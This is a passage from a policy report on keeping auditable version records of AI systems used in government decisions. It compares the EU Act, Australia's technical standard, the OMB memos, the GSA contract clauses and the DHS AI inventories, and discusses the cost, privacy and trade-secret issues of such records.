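Even then, the Act will leave gaps. Article 12 does not require each entry to identify the version, and these articles do not require anyone to store a hash outside the organisation. Logs need only be kept for six months, so in a round lasting eight months, the agency could lawfully delete the first applicants' logs before it had scored the last applicants. An arts or research grant may not count as an essential benefit, in which case these duties would not apply to the agency.

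Australia's technical standard for government AI comes closer to the evidence file. Its *Statement 7* requires agencies to manage versions of their models and data and to record who approved them. It also says agencies should provide a simple way to see which version of each component was in use when a decision was made, and should put a hash identifying the whole system's state in the audit log. It gives appeals and court cases as reasons. *Statement 4* adds that an audit trail may record who modified a system, under what authority and why.

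The standard requires only version management ("must"). It recommends including the hash in the log ("should") and makes recording who made a change optional ("may"). The requirement also exempts third-party software products, which the standard leaves to existing controls. The grants agency bought its scoring service from a vendor, so it could probably claim the exemption.

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI in its April 2025 memo, M-25-21. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess and monitor their effects, train staff and offer a way to appeal. OMB told agencies to stop using any system that did not comply by 3 April 2026. Under a companion memo on buying AI, M-25-22, agencies must write continued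 testing and notice of new AI features into their contracts. These rules are sensible for a system as a whole, but they don't require an agency to record which version handled a particular case.

### The federal purchasing clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the federal government's buying, has gone further on model changes. It published drafts of a contract clause in March and June 2026 and issued the final version at the end of September, effective 19 October. Formal rulemaking is still to come. The clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A grant-scoring service would probably be covered.

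The June draft set out four kinds of notice, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) describe in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*:

- 30 days before a planned material change, such as replacing the model or one of the companies that supply it
- seven days after identifying a change that makes the output materially more biased, less truthful or otherwise worse, or that weakens the safeguards
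- immediately, for an emergency change
- 30 days before withdrawing a model, with a period in which the agency can use the old and new models side by side.

The final clause keeps the seven-day rule and lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). It also combines notice of model changes with access to the successor and tests run by the buyer. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private companies copy this combination. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), had specified 30 days to evaluate a major new version and 15 for a minor one.

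These terms would have helped the grants agency, but less than they seem to. At 50 applications a day, a worse model could have scored 350 applications before a seven-day notice arrived, and more if the vendor was slow to spot the change. A new version that was no worse on average would not trigger a notice, even if it put different people below the cut-off.

Vendors' main objection is that they don't know when the model changes either. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026), from an association of government suppliers, argued that a company building on someone else's model has "no contractual leverage" to get advance notice and often learns of a change only if the developer publishes release notes. The Coalition said the big developers offer standard terms and do not sign statements for each customer's contract. It wanted contractors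 to have to give notice only of changes they knew about or could reasonably discover.

This is partly convincing, because a vendor cannot report a filter that the provider never mentioned. But it can choose a pinned snapshot over an alias and log the model name returned with each answer, both without anyone's permission. Where the vendor cannot find out, the problem remains even if the contract excuses the vendor, so the agency should use the product only at the standard level or below. The Coalition also suggested that GSA negotiate terms directly with the leading model companies and give contractors a list of those that had accepted. That seems a good idea, since the US government has far more bargaining power than a small software company.

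Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) reports that GSA also asked in June whether its draft dealt with foreign control of a model, where changes "could covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions". A duty to give notice can do little about covert changes, because whoever makes them will not announce them. The government's right to test the model itself is more useful. Under the June draft, the government could keep its test questions secret so that a supplier could not prepare for them.

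### What Homeland Security published

People outside a dispute can look at the lists of AI uses that US agencies must publish at least once a year. The Department of Homeland Security listed more than 200 uses in January 2026, nearly 37% more than in July 2025, according to FedScoop (2026).

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed DHS's AI inventory in February and found that it contained the required information. That finding did not establish that any system worked. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* found that the fields about managing risk appeared to be more than 80% empty. Both findings may be right, since DHS rates only 50-odd uses as high-impact and the strictest safeguards apply only to those.

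A completed field can contain little evidence, as in the entry for Mobile Fortify, an app that officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use to identify people from their faces or fingerprints. The answer on monitoring for harm to civil rights is "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", with no results or error rate. An evidence file based on this entry would therefore have no test results. ICE also states that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which another part of DHS operates.

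DHS posted a revised AI inventory in July, months after OMB's April deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the two versions. Customs and Border Protection had downgraded an identity tool for travellers from high-impact without giving a reason, and had erased the risk sections it had already filled in. ICE had moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot" and removed its safeguard entries, which had all been marked "in progress". A translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, a year before the public inventory showed it as running. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that when DHS lowers a system's risk rating, the system's file contains less information.

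The revision also improved some entries. DHS reclassified one airport screening tool as high-impact, and Bowman praised the translation entry for naming the vendor and the risks. But outsiders could identify the deletions only because January's version was public. Nobody would have noticed the same deletions in a private file without an outside copy or hash.

The ratings matter because they determine which safeguards apply, and DHS sets its own. It decided that ELITE, a tool that extracts addresses from records for enforcement officers, was not high-impact, reasoning that officers review the leads before acting. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) calls this kind of argument a fallacy, and the experiments on automation bias support that objection. According to *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026), DHS adopted a policy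 in October that lets its chief AI officer waive any of the policy's requirements, even the bans on particular uses.

Some government uses of AI are missing from the public inventories. DHS's inspector general found 66 that the department had left out without formal justification, EconoTimes reports. According to FedScoop, the FBI's head of AI said the bureau had 139 approved uses, more than double the number in its inventory. Applicants cannot ask for the evidence file on a model if they have no reason to suspect it exists.

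### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Keeping these records would take little computing time or storage. If each of the agency's 12,000 applications produced six log entries, Nakrani's program would record the whole round in about three seconds. The applicants' original files, at 5 megabytes each, would need 60 gigabytes, which is less than the storage on many phones.

Staff time is the main expense. If officers spent five minutes per application writing down their own view before seeing the score, the round would take 1,000 extra hours, or about seven months of one person's work. The agency would also have to pay for independent tests and repeat them after each important change. A small agency might reasonably decide that a scoring model is not worth it. Agencies that use the same product could share the cost of testing it, though each would still need to test its own instructions and rubric.

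A logging program between the staff and the model records uses automatically, and the basic level requires no record of individual uses. The Coalition complained to GSA that a logging duty would be unworkable because it would force every employee to record every use of an AI tool. That would be true if employees had to keep the records by hand, or if the duty covered drafting emails.

Privacy is a harder problem, because a complete file contains personal information that someone could steal. The agency can limit this risk by deleting the text after the last date for an appeal and keeping the hashes. The chain still works, since Nakrani's program can record a document's hash in place of its contents. An applicant who kept the original could later prove that it was the file the agency received, but nobody could reconstruct it from the hash. A short entry, such as a score from 0 to 100, needs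 a random number added before hashing, or anyone with the hash could find the score by trying all 101 possibilities.

Privacy rules can also require vendors to delete evidence. GSA's June draft allowed vendors to keep audit logs only if the logs did not capture government data. It also required vendors to delete all government data when the contract ended, unless the contracting officer said otherwise, and it counted many of the logs as government data. Under such terms, the vendor may lawfully have no records left when an applicant complains. The agency therefore has to store the inputs and outputs itself and export the vendor's logs before the contract ends.

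The same draft excused contractors from disclosing source code, weights or trade secrets. Most of the evidence file doesn't need them. A version identifier, a time, a hash and a list of changes reveal almost nothing that a competitor could use. The vendor's instructions are more sensitive, because a rival could copy them and applicants could tailor their applications to them. The vendor can give the agency a hash of the instructions and show the text to an auditor bound by confidentiality. The auditor can then confirm that the text matches the hash and report whether it contains anything improper, such as an instruction to favour one university.
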